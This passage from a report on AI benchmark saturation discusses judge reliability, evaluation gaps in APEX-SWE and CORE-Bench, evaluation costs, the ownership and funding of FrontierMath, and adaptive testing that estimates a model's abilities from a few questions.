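AI grading is much more reliable when the judge has little to decide. ArXivMath's judge only compares a model's final answer with the reference answer, and it matched the correct label on 99.65% of past responses. BrokenArXiv's judge has to classify how a model responded, and it agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses. The human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

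Another concern is that MathArena uses OpenAI models to write questions, and an OpenAI model leads its ranking. The BrokenArXiv scores provide a partial check, because GPT-6 Astra handled the automated steps for August and GPT-6.1 Sol took over in September. If the switch had favoured Sol, its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 should have grown. Instead, the lead shrank from 8.9 points in August to 2.4 in October. This comparison would not reveal a bias towards OpenAI models in general.

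Dekoninck and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 across 28 models between scores on ArXivMath and scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems, which people wrote. This is good evidence that AI-written questions can measure much the same thing as human-written ones. However, if the models differ widely in ability, the correlation could stay high even if one company's models gained a few points unfairly.

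AI can also help find faults, though people still need to check its work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures from Buchanan and colleagues imply that their AI auditors flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that needed repair, along with 15 that did not.

### More questions from experts

Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests and tests written by experts tend to be less saturated, although part of the effect of size comes from their formula. Extra questions of the same difficulty make a score more precise, but they don't raise the ceiling or cover new abilities. For that, experts have to write harder questions or questions about neglected fields. Akhtar and colleagues also advise designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test, and suggest the point at which the leading models are statistically tied.

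An expert-written test can keep its headroom longer if nobody yet knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved research problems. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest extending ArXivLean in a similar way, by asking models to prove or disprove open conjectures. Any solution would be a useful result, and no model could have memorised it. But such a test can't distinguish between models that all score zero, so it needs easier problems as well.

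### Long tasks from real work

Tasks from real jobs can add both headroom and coverage, but automatic checks often look at only part of the work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that every such benchmark state four things. They illustrate them with a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, in which an agent has to upload a list of users to a storage service:

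- **Represented activity:** the kind of work, here carrying out a procedure and keeping records.
- **Tested setting:** the conditions, here a user file, login details and a simulated storage service.
- **Required work product:** what the next person or system needs, here a working script and an uploaded file that matches the original.
- **Evaluated result:** what the score checks, here whether the script runs and puts a correctly formatted file with some content in the right place.

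The fourth entry is narrower than the third because none of the six tests compares the uploaded users with the original list. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts to see whether this mattered. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first user, and the last scrambled every email address. All three passed the six tests, but when they added one check, all three failed and the correct solution still passed.

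A benchmark can leave out part of a job without being flawed. Hua and colleagues call an omission an evaluation gap if the task or the benchmark's own claims require the missing part. The designers should then add a check or claim less. If only the wider job requires it, the omission is a scope boundary. In one GDPval task, for instance, the model creates a form for assessing the risk of grant applicants. A real office would also need someone to approve and file the form, but GDPval doesn't claim to test that.

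The researchers then examined all 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE. In 13 of them, an agent could change content that should have matched the source data and still pass every test. In one, a script that never contacted the customer-service system and reported zero archived tickets passed all 14 tests. The audit shows that bad work can pass, but it doesn't show how often models submit such work. Eleven of the 13 tasks involved collections of records, where checking that a file exists is much easier than checking everything in it.

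This remedy makes scores more meaningful but doesn't add room for them to rise, except that stricter checks may lower some scores. It also takes little work compared with writing new tasks. The record fits on one page, and the storage task needed only one extra check.

A test of real work can stay useful even after the leaders tie. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents rerun the code from research papers to reproduce the results. They found 15 task errors and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, many of which would have been hard to spot before agents became good enough to run into them. The leading agents still scored close to 100% after the repairs, so the researchers measured other things:

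- GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one harness and 51.3% in another.
- Five agents succeeded in 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%.
- In a small randomised study, people who worked with an agent finished about twice as fast.

These measurements are more useful to a company choosing and using an agent than another test with lower scores would be. Harder tests are still necessary to find out what the best models can't do.

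### The bill and who pays it

Running a test can cost far more than writing it. The table includes this report's own calculations for MathArena and FrontierMath.

| Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Writing one ArXivMath edition | $100 and a day of human review |
| Running MathArena's 373 current questions once | $400 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $4,300 for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Running 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks | $40,000 |
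| Writing 300 FrontierMath problems | up to $1.1 million |
| Having experts grade one model on GDPval | a year of full-time work |

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under shared conditions, spent $40,000 on 21,730 attempts. The average was less than $2 per attempt, but the cost of running a whole benchmark once varied by a factor of about 10,000. An independent reproduction cost $46,000.

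Such bills limit how often researchers can test the best models. *GardenBench* (2026) is meant to run daily, but its budget allowed only one run every two weeks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models it tested least often. MathArena skipped its July 2026 edition of ArXivMath for lack of money.

The FrontierMath figure is much less certain. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, used job advertisements to estimate a total of $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each, plus salaries and overheads. OpenAI commissioned only 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. With the other assumptions unchanged, the upper estimate falls to about $1.1 million.

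OpenAI owns those 300 problems and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. The 50 hidden problems offer only a little protection against an unfair advantage. If a model scored about 90%, a gap of up to roughly 9 points between its scores on the hidden and visible problems could plausibly be due to chance.

AI companies pay for much of the work of measuring their models. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic among its past clients, along with METR and the UK government. OpenAI also paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Epoch AI has other income. It raised over $10 million in 2025, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). But companies have more reason to pay for tests on which their models are improving than for tests of neglected work or social harms. Governments also fund some of the research. Bulgaria's education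 ministry partly funded MathArena's, and Buchanan and colleagues thank US government agencies as well as Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Creating tests is limited by know-how as well as money. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while people know much less about how to create meaningful tests for the best models.

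### Sixteen questions instead of thousands

Adaptive testing reduces the cost by choosing questions to suit each model. A school might use the same idea to avoid giving a strong pupil dozens of easy sums. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the model's abilities, based on how earlier models performed.
2. Calculate the model's chance of answering each available question correctly.
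3. Ask the question whose answer should tell you the most.
4. Update the estimate and repeat.

In the simplest version, the information from a question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.05 when it is 95%, so a question the model will almost certainly get right provides about a fifth as much information as one it has an even chance of getting right.

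Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. Their method estimates one general ability and some narrower ones, then picks the questions that should most improve its predictions for other tasks. After a new model had answered 16 questions, the method predicted its scores on 112 tasks the model hadn't attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

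The researchers also accounted for the length of each question and answer in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Choosing questions by their expected information divided by their expected number of tokens cut the tokens needed for that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions with the fewest expected tokens worked much worse, because many of them provided little information.

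An error of 7 points is small enough to judge whether a model is worth testing further, but too large to rank the leading models. Asking 128 questions instead of 16 only brought the error below 6 points. Asking so few questions also depends on first building the full dataset, which required about 7 million answers. Most of the models in the study were simpler than today's best, because the main analysis excluded reasoning models. A small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned at length.

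Although the 112 tasks were new to the model being tested, the method already had other models' answers to them, so it could learn, for example, that models good at algebra also tend to be good at physics. It couldn't do this for a kind of task that no model had tried. Like factor analysis, adaptive testing can't reveal an ability that none of the available questions test, such as clock reading.

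Choosing cheap questions could narrow the test further. The cost-saving version selected many short general-knowledge questions and dropped some longer mathematics problems. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that long projects may require abilities their mostly short questions don't measure. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful for routine checks on familiar abilities, and the money it saves could help pay for the long, hand-graded tasks it can't replace.
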